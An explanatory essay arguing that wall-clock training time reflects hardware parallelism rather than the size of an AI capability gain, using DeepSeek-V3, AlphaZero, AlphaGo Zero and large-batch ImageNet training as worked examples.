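# Wall-Clock Training Time and Hardware Parallelism: Do Training Hours Measure an AI Capability Gain?

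## What a training run is and how its length is measured

In a training run, a neural network learns an ability from data or from practice. Wall-clock training time is the time that passes between the start and the end of the run. News reports that an AI system has reached a new level of skill often include this figure, such as the number of hours it took to go from random moves to expert play, or the number of days it took to learn a kind of task. Some writers treat the figure as evidence about how fast AI can pass through the range of human skill, from beginner to world champion.

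However, the hours depend on the hardware. Large training runs use thousands of chips at once, and the same run usually finishes sooner on more of them. How much sooner depends on which parts of the computation can happen at the same time and which must happen in sequence.

### Models, gradients and steps

A neural network, or model, is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion of them. The parameters start with random values, so the model's output is useless at first. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, which is a measure of how bad the output is. A language model is trained on text that software has cut into word fragments, called tokens, and the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next.

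The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training lowers the loss by slightly decreasing the parameters whose rate is positive and slightly increasing those whose rate is negative. Ben-Nun and Hoefler (2018) write this procedure as a short loop in *Demystifying Parallel and Distributed Deep Learning*. The program draws a batch of examples from the training data and loads the current parameters. It runs the model forward on the batch to get the loss, then works backward through the model to get the gradient. It uses the gradient to compute a change to the parameters, stores the new parameters, and repeats with another batch. One pass through this loop is a step, and the number of examples or tokens in the batch is the batch size.

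Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, put the basic version into one line:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ · g(θₜ₋₁; Bₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the parameters after step t, Bₜ for the batch, g for the average gradient over that batch, and ηₜ for the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move. Because g depends on the old parameters θₜ₋₁, step 2 cannot compute its gradient until step 1 has produced θ₁.

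A small example shows what goes wrong when two training steps are computed at once instead of in sequence. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and turns an input x into the output θx. Its one training example says that the input 2 should give 6, so the right value of θ is 3. Let the loss be the squared error, the learning rate 0.1 and the starting value of θ 1. The output is then 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16, so the first step moves θ to 2.6. There the gradient is only −3.2, and the second step moves θ to 2.92. If two chips instead compute both steps at once from the same start to save time, each computes a gradient of −16, and the two changes together move θ to 4.2, well past 3.

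Asynchronous training is an exception to the rule that each step waits for the one before, because chips go ahead with whatever parameters they have. *PipeDream* (2018), a paper on a system for training across several chips, points out that this reduces the time the chips spend idle. However, some updates are then computed from out-of-date parameters, as in the toy case. Shallue and colleagues used only synchronous training in their experiments, in which every chip waits, because it is more popular and has advantages over asynchronous training. "Step" below always means a synchronous step.

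Computing the full gradient would require a pass through the whole data set for every step, so training estimates it from a batch of examples instead. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, show that the variance of this estimate falls in inverse proportion to the batch size. With less noise, training can take larger steps and so needs fewer of them, but the savings shrink beyond a critical batch size.

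### Splitting a step among chips

Steps run one after another, but much of the work within a step can be done at the same time. The gradient for one example does not normally depend on the gradient for another, and the batch gradient is their average, so data parallelism splits the batch across chips. Suppose a batch has 1,000 examples and there are ten chips, each with its own copy of the model. Each chip computes the average gradient over 100 examples. The chips then exchange and average their ten results, and each makes the same change to its copy of the parameters, so the copies match again before the next step. Apart from rounding, this is the same update that one chip would have made after processing all 1,000 examples alone, but it takes about a tenth of the time, plus the time for the exchange.

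Shallue and colleagues note that the method suits any kind of neural network, provided the training objective is a sum over examples. Large models also need other ways of dividing the work, not least because a single chip's memory cannot hold them:

- Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic of a single layer of the model among several chips.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line.

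Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. These models can also use expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) argue in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism are the only ways to parallelize the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work. Large runs combine several of these methods.

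### What to count

People use at least five quantities to describe the "length" or "size" of a training effort, and extra chips affect them differently. The last column of the table assumes that adding chips causes no loss of efficiency and that the batch size stays the same.

| Measure | What it counts | Same run on ten times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Hours or days from the start of the run to its end | A tenth |
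| Chip-hours | Number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran | Unchanged |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations in the run, in FLOP (floating-point operations) | Unchanged |
| Number of steps | Updates of the parameters, one after another | Unchanged |
| Calendar time of research | Months or years a field spends on the ideas, data and trial runs behind the result | Unchanged |

A company pays for chip-hours, which are easy to confuse with compute, the amount of arithmetic done. A fast, busy chip does more arithmetic in an hour than a slow or idle one. Compute depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data. For each parameter and token, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count two operations, a multiplication and an addition, in the forward pass through a model's main layers, and four in the backward pass. The total is about six operations per token for each parameter that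 the token uses.

Neither quantity measures capability. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million on better chips and performed about as well or worse. Much of this elevenfold difference comes from the models' design. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, while the Llama model uses all 405 billion.

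Two identities connect the measures to wall-clock time. The first goes through compute:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves in practice. Doubling the number of chips halves the time if utilisation holds steady, and does less if the extra chips spend part of the day waiting. The second identity goes through steps:

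time = number of steps × average time per step

Shallue and colleagues measure the length of a training run in steps because the number of steps needed to reach a given quality carries over from one machine to another. The time per step depends on the hardware. More chips can therefore shorten a run either by processing the same batch faster or by processing a larger batch in the same time, so that the run needs fewer steps.

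The second route can use more compute. A run with a larger batch may process more data in total and still finish sooner, as long as it takes fewer steps. McCandlish and colleagues therefore treat time and compute separately, and describe the tradeoff between them with a curve for each level of performance.

### Work, depth and Brent's bound

To work out how much extra processors can speed up a computation, computer scientists draw it as a network of operations, with an arrow from one operation to another wherever the second needs the result of the first. The work, W, is the total number of operations. The depth, D, is the number of operations on the longest chain of arrows. If every operation takes one unit of time, the computation takes W units on a single processor and still takes D units on an unlimited number of processors.

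For N processors the time T lies between two limits, a result known as Brent's bound after Brent (1974), who studied the parallel evaluation of arithmetic expressions. *High-Performance Parallel Graph Coloring with Strong Guarantees on Work, Depth, and Quality* (2020) states it in this form:

max(W/N, D) ≤ T ≤ W/N + D

The lower limit holds because N processors can do at most N operations per unit of time, and adding processors doesn't shorten the longest chain of dependent operations. The upper limit follows from sorting the operations into D rounds, so that each operation needs results only from earlier rounds. A round with w operations takes N processors w/N units of time, rounded up, which is less than w/N + 1. The total for all D rounds is therefore less than W/N + D. Ben-Nun and Hoefler present the same bound, but misprint the lower limit as the smaller of W/N and D instead of the larger.

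Averaging gradients over a batch involves adding up a list of numbers, so addition is a good example. A list of 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. If they are done as a running total, each addition needs the result of the one before, so the depth is 1,023 and a second processor doesn't help. If the numbers are added in pairs, and the resulting sums are then added in pairs until one remains, the depth is only 10. With 64 processors, Brent's bound puts the time for the paired version between 16 and 26 units, and counting round by round gives 21. With 512 processors it takes 10 units, and adding more processors doesn't reduce the time further.

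Depth thus depends on the method used, and a different method for the same job may have far less of it. For any one method, adding processors eventually stops reducing the running time. *Nearly Work-Efficient Parallel DFS in Undirected Graphs* (2023) puts this limit at about W/D processors, where W is the total work and D is the depth. Beyond that, the running time levels off at the depth.

A training run has much more work than depth. Ben-Nun and Hoefler calculated both for the common types of layer and found that a layer's work grows with the product of its dimensions, while its depth grows at most with their logarithm. The remaining depth comes from what Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the serial dependencies between layers and between batches. A signal must pass through the layers in order, and the steps must follow one another. The depth of the whole run is therefore roughly the depth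 of one step times the number of steps. A bigger batch can reduce that depth by reducing the number of steps, which adding chips at the same batch size cannot do.

Brent's bound treats the passing of results between processors as free. On real machines the time lost to communication between chips comes on top.

### Amdahl's law and two kinds of scaling

A cruder rule is often enough. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a job that does not benefit from extra processors limits the gain from adding them. If a fraction s of the job is serial and the rest divides perfectly among N processors, then

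speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a job needs 100 hours on one chip and 1% of it is serial, one hour of the work can't be split across chips. With 100 chips the job takes 1.99 hours, a speed-up of about 50. With 1,000 chips the speed-up is about 91, and it can't exceed 100 however many chips are added. Scaling efficiency, the speed-up divided by the factor by which the number of chips increased, drops from 50% at 100 chips to 9% at 1,000.

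Amdahl's law describes strong scaling, in which the job stays the same and more chips finish it sooner. In weak scaling, the job grows in proportion to the number of chips, and the duration stays about the same. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with bigger computers tend to take on bigger problems, and that serial work then limits the speedup much less. If 1,000 processors run an enlarged job and spend 1% of the time on serial work, one processor would need about 990 times as long for the same job. A claim that training "scales" to some number of chips can refer to either kind of scaling, but only strong scaling reduces the hours needed to reach a given capability.

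### The DeepSeek-V3 run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives unusually full figures. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 GPUs, which are Nvidia chips for AI work. Pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learned to predict text, covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours. A second stage, which let the model handle longer texts, took 119,000 GPU-hours, and a third, which turned it into a useful assistant, took 5,000. Dividing the pre-training GPU-hours by the 2,048 GPUs gives 1,301 hours, or 54.2 days, which is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months.

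The totals leave out earlier research and trial runs. Some of these trials were large. To test one change to the training objective, DeepSeek trained two models of 229 billion parameters on 540 billion tokens each, one with the change and one without. The 54 days cover only the final run, so they don't include the time the company spent working out what to run.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper by DeepSeek staff, gives the figures needed for the two identities. Training took about 250 billion operations per token, so the 14.8 trillion tokens required 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each GPU achieved 385 trillion operations per second, which was 38.9% of its peak speed in a standard 16-bit number format. Together, the 2,048 GPUs performed 7.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Dividing the total FLOP by this rate gives a training time of 54.3 days.

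Training time also equals the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. DeepSeek's full-size batch was 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, or 63 million tokens. The whole data set makes about 235,000 such batches, which take 54.2 days at 19.926 seconds per step. The actual number of steps was a little higher because DeepSeek began with smaller batches.

The agreement between the two routes is to be expected, because engineers calculate utilisation from the measured speed. Utilisation also depends on which operations are counted. Zhao and colleagues give 43.7% for the same run when they include certain operations in the model's attention layers that others leave out. Including them raises the compute by the same proportion, so the number of days does not change. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a more independent check. It applied general formulas to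 the size of the model and its data, and obtained 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about a tenth of the reported total.

Now keep the 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training and change the number of chips:

| GPUs | Wall-clock time for 2.664 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 205 (a tenth) | 542 days |
| 2,048 (the actual run) | 54.2 days |
| 20,480 (ten times) | 5.4 days |

The final model and the compute would be the same in each case. But the 5.4-day figure assumes perfect scaling, which DeepSeek's setup would not have achieved. The batch came to 7.5 sequences per GPU on 2,048 GPUs and would come to less than one on 20,480, so the company would have had to enlarge the batch or split the work into smaller pieces.

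The pipeline would also have limited the speed-up. A tenfold speed-up requires steps of 1.99 seconds, but Zhao and colleagues recorded 2.06 seconds of idle time in the pipeline stages in every step. By the formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, that idle time depends on the number of stages and on how long each takes to process one small portion of the batch, so adding more copies of the same pipeline would not reduce it. Even if everything else in the step took no time, the run could not have finished in 5.4 days unless engineers rearranged the pipeline.

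The 542-day estimate is safer, because smaller clusters usually waste less, but it assumes that the model could be trained on 205 chips. DeepSeek divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs, which takes 1,024 chips. On 205 chips, the company would have needed a different layout with enough memory to hold the model.

According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek designed the cluster's network to connect up to 16,384 GPUs but installed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". The number 2,048 therefore had nothing to do with the learning problem. With all 16,384 GPUs and perfect scaling, the same pre-training would have taken a little under seven days.

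## The argument that hours are not a property of the capability gain

### Three days, four hours and 49 years

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

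In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) contrasted the program's "3 days of self-play" with the centuries humans took to learn Go. The post continued his dispute with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the possibility that a single AI system could improve so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky's case, however, rested mainly on other points. One was that Go programs had improved within two calendar years from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Another was that DeepMind had left out everything humans knew about Go, and the program played better without it. Both points would stand even if the final run had taken three weeks. Most of his original argument for foom was about AI systems that improve themselves, and the post says this argument did not depend on the example of Go.

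Hanson's reply, which did not depend on training hours either, was that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Hanson thought a system that could do most of the work in the economy would need complex combinations of such tools, so finding another was weak evidence about how fast that system might improve.

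Others did take the hours as evidence. *Alpha Go Zero comments*, a forum post about the same paper, expressed surprise that learning Go from scratch took days, when its writer had guessed three months to years. In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a generalised version of the program that also played chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and the press made more of it. *Google's AI became the world's best chess player in just four hours*, in The Week, said the program needed only that long to learn "everything there was to know about chess". Dockrill (2017) wrote that an AI could master the game "in a few spare hours". The New Yorker (2019) was more careful and mentioned the "massive cluster of specialized Google hardware" on which the program trained.

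*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures calendar time instead. It finds that AI took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human. In 1957, a program played at about 800 on the Elo rating scale, a typical beginner's score. In 2006, the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, above the highest rating any human has held. AI Impacts did not end the count in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, because winning a match does not prove a higher rating. The starting date is less certain because it comes from a chart whose sources the group could not find.

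Katja Grace (2020) estimated in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that AI took more than 30 years to cross that range, from some time before 1987 to 2017. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's figure of two years, which covers only the last part of that period, when AI went from below professional level to well above it.

Forty-nine years is about 100,000 times as long as four hours. The 49 years cover the work of a whole field, which had to invent its methods and wait for better computers, while the four hours cover a single run of a finished method on whatever hardware its owner chose.

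### The hardware behind the hours

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the hardware used to train AlphaZero. The program played its practice games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and 64 second-generation TPUs trained the network on those games. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours and 300,000 training steps.

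Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, so one chip would have needed about 2.3 years to play the same games. The 64 training chips add 256 chip-hours, or about 11 days on one of them. The table applies the same calculation to other points in the AlphaZero runs, counting only the chips that played games.

| Milestone | Wall-clock time | Steps | Chip-hours | Years on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
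| Shogi: overtakes the program Elmo | under 2 hours | 110,000 | under 10,000 | under 1.2 |
| Chess: overtakes Stockfish | 4 hours | 300,000 | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| Go: overtakes AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 165,000 | 40,000 | 4.6 |
| Chess: whole run | 9 hours | 700,000 | 45,000 | 5.1 |
| Go: whole run | 34 hours | 700,000 | 170,000 | 19.4 |

The number of games provides a check. The chess run produced 44 million games in nine hours, or 3.7 chip-seconds per game. AlphaZero spent 40 milliseconds on each move. If each chip played one game at a time, a game lasted about 92 moves, counting both players, which is a plausible length for chess.

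Commentators noticed at once that the training time depended on the hardware. The Register, in *Checkmate*, reported that Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, had put it at roughly two years per TPU. Current Analysis, in *The Chess Dominance of Google's AlphaZero Teaches Us More About Chips* (2017), said of the four hours that "it's all about the chips". That overstates the role of hardware, because the same chips would not have come close to AlphaZero's result without the learning method.

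DeepMind later reported longer training times for Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote in *AlphaZero* that the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, after 30 hours, compared with eight in the paper a year earlier, and that the whole Go run took 13 days instead of 34 hours. They did not explain the difference, which may come from changed settings as well as changed hardware.

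The hardware used to train AlphaGo Zero is easier to get wrong, because "4 TPUs" often appears next to "three days". Yudkowsky's post has both in one sentence, and a chart in DeepMind's (2017) announcement lists the program at 4 TPUs. The finished program played its matches on those four chips. Silver and colleagues trained the network with 64 GPU workers and 19 CPU servers, and they did not say how many more machines played the practice games.

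*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, a 2018 blog post, estimates the missing figure, which is the number of TPUs that played the training games. A machine that takes 0.4 seconds per move can make 648,000 moves in 72 hours. The run produced 4.9 million games, or about a billion moves if a game averages 211, so around 1,595 machines must have been playing at once. The post assumes that each had four TPUs, for a total of 6,380. This may be too many, since the AlphaZero figures suggest about one chip for each game in progress. A single machine with four TPUs would have needed about 13 years to play the games of the three-day run under the post's assumption, or about 3 years if each game needed only one chip.

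### The four premises

The argument against using training hours as a measure of the gain can be set out as follows:

1. The computation that a training run performs fixes the gain in capability.
2. More or fewer chips can share that computation without changing its result.
3. The wall-clock time of the run varies with the number of chips.
4. Whatever varies while the gain stays the same is not intrinsic to the gain.

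It follows that wall-clock training time is not intrinsic to the gain.

A quantity is intrinsic to a capability gain if the gain and the computation behind it are enough to determine that quantity. Someone who knew exactly which games AlphaZero played and how each step changed its parameters could count the steps, but would also need to know about the chips to work out that the steps took nine hours. The nine hours are thus partly an artifact of the circumstances in which DeepMind produced the result.

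Builders make the same distinction. Suppose a house takes 6,000 person-hours. Ten people who each work 40 hours a week finish it in 15 weeks, and thirty people finish it in five. The house is the same, so the number of weeks depends on the crew as well as the house. Person-hours describe the job better, though they also fall if the crew gets better tools. Some of the time does not depend on the size of the crew, because concrete takes days to harden and the walls cannot go up before the foundations are in.

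Premises 1 to 3 are claims about how training works, and experiments can test them. The evidence for premise 2 comes mainly from image-recognition models, which engineers have trained on very different numbers of chips. Premise 4 is a claim about what it means to be a property of something.

### Four imagined runs

Suppose DeepMind had saved the state of the chess run after two hours, switched the chips off for 30 days and then resumed. AlphaZero would have taken 30 days and four hours to overtake Stockfish, about 180 times as long as it actually took. It would still have trained for the same 300,000 steps, played the same 19 million or so games and become exactly as strong.

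Counting only running time would still leave the hours dependent on hardware, because a run on a single chip never stops and yet takes years. In principle, one chip can reproduce what many chips did by doing their jobs one after another and storing the results in between. Gian-Carlo Pascutto estimated how long this would take for a second, 40-day run of AlphaGo Zero, in a message to a Go programming mailing list that David (2017) answered. Pascutto's consumer graphics card needed about 9.3 seconds for a move that took DeepMind 0.4 seconds. At 200 moves per game, the 29 million games of that run would have taken the card about 1,700 years. Ten volunteers with such cards could have done it in 170 years, and eighty in about 20. If the duration of a run measured how hard it is for AI to pass through the human range in Go, the answer could be anything from 40 days to 1,700 years, depending on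 the hardware.

Replacing the chips with the same number of chips that are twice as fast in every respect cuts the run from four hours to two and from 20,000 chip-hours to 10,000, so chip-hours are not a property of the capability gain either. Of the usual measures, only the numbers of operations and steps stay the same.

A run whose steps cannot be divided among chips is a harder case for the argument. AlphaZero's chess run took about 46 milliseconds per step. Suppose a run had 700,000 steps of that length, and only one chip could work on each step. It would take about nine hours on either one chip or 10,000, so premise 2 fails for any number of chips above one, and premise 3 fails with it. Even then, the sequence of 700,000 steps is intrinsic but the nine hours are not, because chips half as fast would take 18.

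Strictly speaking, a pause or a slower chip is enough to establish the conclusion, because either one changes the hours without changing the gain. But people who quote training times usually want to know how quickly AI could improve, so they mainly need to know whether the hours can shrink. That depends on premise 2 holding when more chips are added, which is the case where the premise is weakest.

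### Objections

**Work and depth may still be intrinsic.** Even if the hours depend on the hardware, the total number of operations (the work) and the longest chain of dependent operations (the depth) stay the same as long as the algorithm does. AlphaGo Zero's self-play is an example of such a chain. DeepMind generated games in rounds of 25,000, with the best network so far playing each round. Games in a round can run in parallel, but the moves within a game must be played in order. The longest game the program allowed was 722 moves, which takes 289 seconds at 0.4 seconds per move. The 4.9 million games make 196 rounds, so if each round had to wait for one game of that length, self-play would take about 16 hours, no matter how many chips of that speed were used. Most games end much sooner, so the actual minimum was probably lower.

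This objection is correct, but it doesn't change the conclusion about hours. It means that a gain made by a given method does have a size, which should be stated in operations and steps.

The number of games played is another measure that doesn't depend on the chips. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post estimated that humans have played about 5 trillion games of Go, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero, and concluded that the program learned a million times more efficiently than civilisation. But the same commenter estimated that a serious player plays 44,000 games in a lifetime. By that count AlphaGo Zero needed more than a hundred lifetimes of practice, which makes it look much less efficient than one person. Other commenters objected that people learn Go largely by solving problems and discussing games, so the number of games they play is a poor measure of their learning. Counting games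 removes the dependence on hardware but doesn't settle whether to compare the program with one player or with all of humanity. The "centuries" on the human side also depend on how many people were playing, much as training hours depend on the number of chips.

**Premise 2 holds only within limits.** Each of AlphaZero's 64 training chips handled 64 of the 4,096 positions in a batch. At that batch size, data parallelism could use at most 4,096 chips, with one position each. Adding chips would also affect self-play. At 46 milliseconds per step, the network changed about 80 times during the 3.7 seconds that a chess game took. With ten times as many chips for both playing and training, and perfect scaling, it would change about 800 times. The network that started a game would then be much further out of date by the time the game reached the training chips. The run would no longer perform quite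 the same computation, and might not produce an equally strong player.

Slower runs can also be more efficient. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a 2019 paper on the Go program KataGo, compares two earlier attempts to repeat DeepMind's work. Facebook's ELF OpenGo trained for two weeks, while the volunteer project Leela Zero trained for years, and its slower pace reduced the delays and overhead of running many machines at once. Training hours and computation are therefore not fully independent, so premise 2 holds only roughly and within a limited range. That range is still wide enough to make "four hours" a poor description of the gain.

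**Compute changes with the algorithm.** KataGo is the best example. By the paper's rough estimate, it learned about ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero, with a network the same size as ELF's. The saving also varied with skill level. Jane Street's earlier account of the project, *Accelerating self-play learning in Go*, put it at almost 100-fold for some early parts of training and about 5-fold for reaching a strong professional level. The AI researcher Eric Jang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that KataGo had cut the compute needed for a really strong Go program 40-fold, and that a few thousand dollars of rented compute could now do what once took DeepMind a team of scientists and millions of dollars.

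So the rise from random play to superhuman Go does not require one fixed amount of compute, and by premise 4, compute is not intrinsic to the gain either. One could define an intrinsic amount as the least compute any possible algorithm would need, but nobody knows that amount for Go or chess.

I think the defender of the argument has to accept this. Premise 1 is about the computation that a particular run performs, and a different algorithm performs a different computation. The number of operations and steps is therefore a property of the gain only relative to a given algorithm. That is still a better basis for comparison than hours, which change even when the algorithm stays the same.

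Elapsed time can matter even if it is not a property of the capability gain. Neighbours of a building site lose their view after five weeks if the crew is large, even though a smaller crew would have taken 15. Similarly, if a company's AI system gains a dangerous ability overnight, everyone else has one night to prepare. For questions like how long others have to prepare, the right measure is the hours training takes on the hardware the company actually owns.

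Hours are also useful when the hardware stays the same. To find out how useful human games were for training, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It was better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. When computing resources are equal, comparing hours amounts to comparing compute, and the result is evidence about the two methods. The comparison with AlphaGo Lee, which Silver and colleagues say took several months to train, is much weaker evidence because both the hardware and the training procedure were different.

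Finally, a fast run shows that one gain can be made quickly, but the next may need far more computation, even in the same game. In December 2017, DeepMind showed that a program using its method and Google's chips could go from random moves to beating Stockfish within four hours. AlphaGo Zero took three days to reach the strength at which it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The version that beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger program, 89–11 had twice as many network layers and trained for 40 days.

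## ImageNet training from 29 hours to minutes

Image recognition offers the cleanest test of premise 2, the claim that more or fewer chips can share a training computation without changing its result. From 2017 onwards, many teams trained the same model, ResNet-50, on the same data, ImageNet, to nearly the same accuracy with very different numbers of chips. ResNet-50 is a neural network with about 25 million parameters. ImageNet has 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. Teams measure the model's error on another 50,000 images kept out of training. Error is the share of these images for which the model's first choice of category is wrong, and accuracy is 100% minus the error.

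In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook compared a training run on one server with a run on 32 servers. Both runs used Nvidia P100 GPUs and lasted 90 epochs, or passes through the training set, so they processed the same number of images. The step counts, step times and GPU-hours in the table are calculated from the paper's published figures.

| | One server | 32 servers |
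|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 256 |
| Batch size | 256 | 8,192 |
| Images per GPU in each step | 32 | 32 |
| Steps | about 450,000 | about 14,000 |
| Time per step | 0.23 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| Wall-clock time | 29 hours | 1 hour |
| GPU-hours | 232 | 256 |
| Error (mean and standard deviation of five runs) | 23.60% ± 0.12 | 23.74% ± 0.09 |

With 32 times as many GPUs, the run was 29 times faster, a scaling efficiency of about 90%. Each step took slightly longer than on eight GPUs, so the whole speedup came from taking fewer steps. The 256 GPUs therefore performed a different computation, with far fewer and larger batches, but reached almost the same error.

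The gap of 0.14 percentage points amounts to 70 of the 50,000 test images. It is about twice its standard error, based on the spread between runs, so the larger batch may have slightly reduced accuracy. Batches of 512 to 4,096 gave error rates between 23.48% and 23.56%, no worse than the baseline.

In *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, Akiba, Suzuki and Fukuda (2017) cut the time to 15 minutes with 1,024 GPUs of the same type and a batch size of 32,768. That is again 256 GPU-hours, but the accuracy was only 74.9%, against Facebook's 76.3%. The totals match partly by coincidence. Akiba and colleagues measured 80% scaling efficiency relative to one eight-GPU server, which implies that one server running their software would have needed about 204 GPU-hours, fewer than the 232 Facebook's needed.

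Their paper also makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it was. Its table of earlier results pairs the 29-hour run with 75.3% accuracy, the figure from the original ResNet paper, but Facebook's own eight-GPU baseline reached 76.4%. Later papers on training speed copied the pairing.

### Scaling the learning rate

Enlarging the batch without changing anything else would have made the model less accurate. A run with a batch of 8,192 has 1/32 as many steps as a run with a batch of 256, so each step has to move the parameters further. Goyal and colleagues used a linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. The rate was 0.1 for a batch of 256 and 3.2 for a batch of 8,192.

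To see why this might work, compare k small steps with one large step on the same images. In the same notation as before, with η for the learning rate, the k small steps give

θₜ₊ₖ = θₜ − η · [g(θₜ; B₁) + g(θₜ₊₁; B₂) + … + g(θₜ₊ₖ₋₁; Bₖ)]

while one step on all k batches together, with learning rate η′, gives

θ′ = θₜ − (η′/k) · [g(θₜ; B₁) + g(θₜ; B₂) + … + g(θₜ; Bₖ)]

The brackets differ only in that the small steps use updated parameters each time. If the gradient hardly changes over k small steps, the two brackets are nearly equal, and setting η′ = kη makes the results nearly equal. Goyal and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the gradient hardly changes. The assumption fails in the earlier toy model with one parameter, where a step of twice the length overshoots the target.

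It also fails early in real training, when the network changes quickly. The remedy was gradual warmup, in which the learning rate starts at 0.1 and rises by a constant amount at each step until it reaches 3.2 after five epochs. The table shows the results of other choices at a batch size of 8,192.

| Learning rate | Warmup | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | Gradual, over five epochs | 23.74% |
| 3.2 | None | 24.84% |
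| 3.2 | Constant rate of 0.1 for five epochs, then a jump | 25.88% |
| 0.57 (0.1 × √32) | Gradual | 26.22% |
| 0.1 (unscaled) | Not needed | 41.67% |

A constant warmup was worse than none, because the error shot up when the learning rate jumped and the model never fully recovered. The square-root rule has a theoretical argument behind it, since gradient noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, but it worked poorly here.

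Part of the success also came from setting certain scaling factors in the network to zero at the start, so that each block of layers at first passed its input straight through. Without this change, the error at a batch size of 8,192 was 24.11%. Premise 2 thus depended on a training recipe, and the one hour doesn't include the time spent finding it.

### How far the batch could grow

The recipe worked for batches of up to about 8,000 images. At 16,384 the error rose to 24.79%, and training diverged beyond about 64,000, meaning the loss grew instead of shrinking. Somewhere in this range, averaging over more images no longer makes up for taking fewer steps.

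Facebook's team tested whether a bigger data set would raise the limit. They trained on 6.8 million images in 5,000 categories and found a similarly shaped curve, with an error of 25.83% at a batch size of 256 and 26.09% at 8,192. ResNet-101, a deeper network, lost slightly more accuracy, with its error rising from 22.08% to 22.36%.

A different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, did raise the limit. Layer-wise adaptive rate scaling (LARS) gives each layer its own learning rate, which is higher where the layer's parameters are large compared with their gradient. This prevents a rate that suits most layers from throwing a few of them off course. You, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ImageNet Training in Minutes*, set their accuracies with LARS beside Facebook's:

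| Batch size | 256 | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's recipe | 76.3% | 76.2% | 75.2% | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| With LARS | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.4% | 73.2% |

The LARS runs start with accuracy a point lower because the team made fewer random alterations to the training images, which help a model cope with new ones. But their accuracy holds steady up to a batch size of 32,768, four times Facebook's limit. The limit of 8,000 was therefore due to the training method, not the task of recognising these images.

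Yang You and colleagues also provide a closer test of premise 2 than Facebook's main comparison, because they changed the number of chips and kept the batch size at 32,768. The run took an hour on 512 of Intel's Knights Landing chips and 20 minutes on 2,048, with the same number of steps. Their table lists 75.4% accuracy for both. Four times the chips made the run three times as fast, so total chip-hours rose from 512 to about 683.

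### When two runs count as the same run

The strictest standard requires both runs to make identical changes to the parameters at every step. Gradient accumulation meets this standard, apart from rounding. A server computes the gradient for one part of a batch at a time, adds each gradient to a running total, and changes the parameters only after it has finished the whole batch. Eight GPUs can process a batch of 8,192 images this way in 32 rounds of 256.

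Facebook's team used the method for batches of about 12,000 and above because they didn't have enough GPUs to run them directly. They checked it against distributed training and got equivalent results. Eight GPUs could thus have run the same learning algorithm through the same 14,000 updates as the 256 GPUs, in about 29 hours instead of one.

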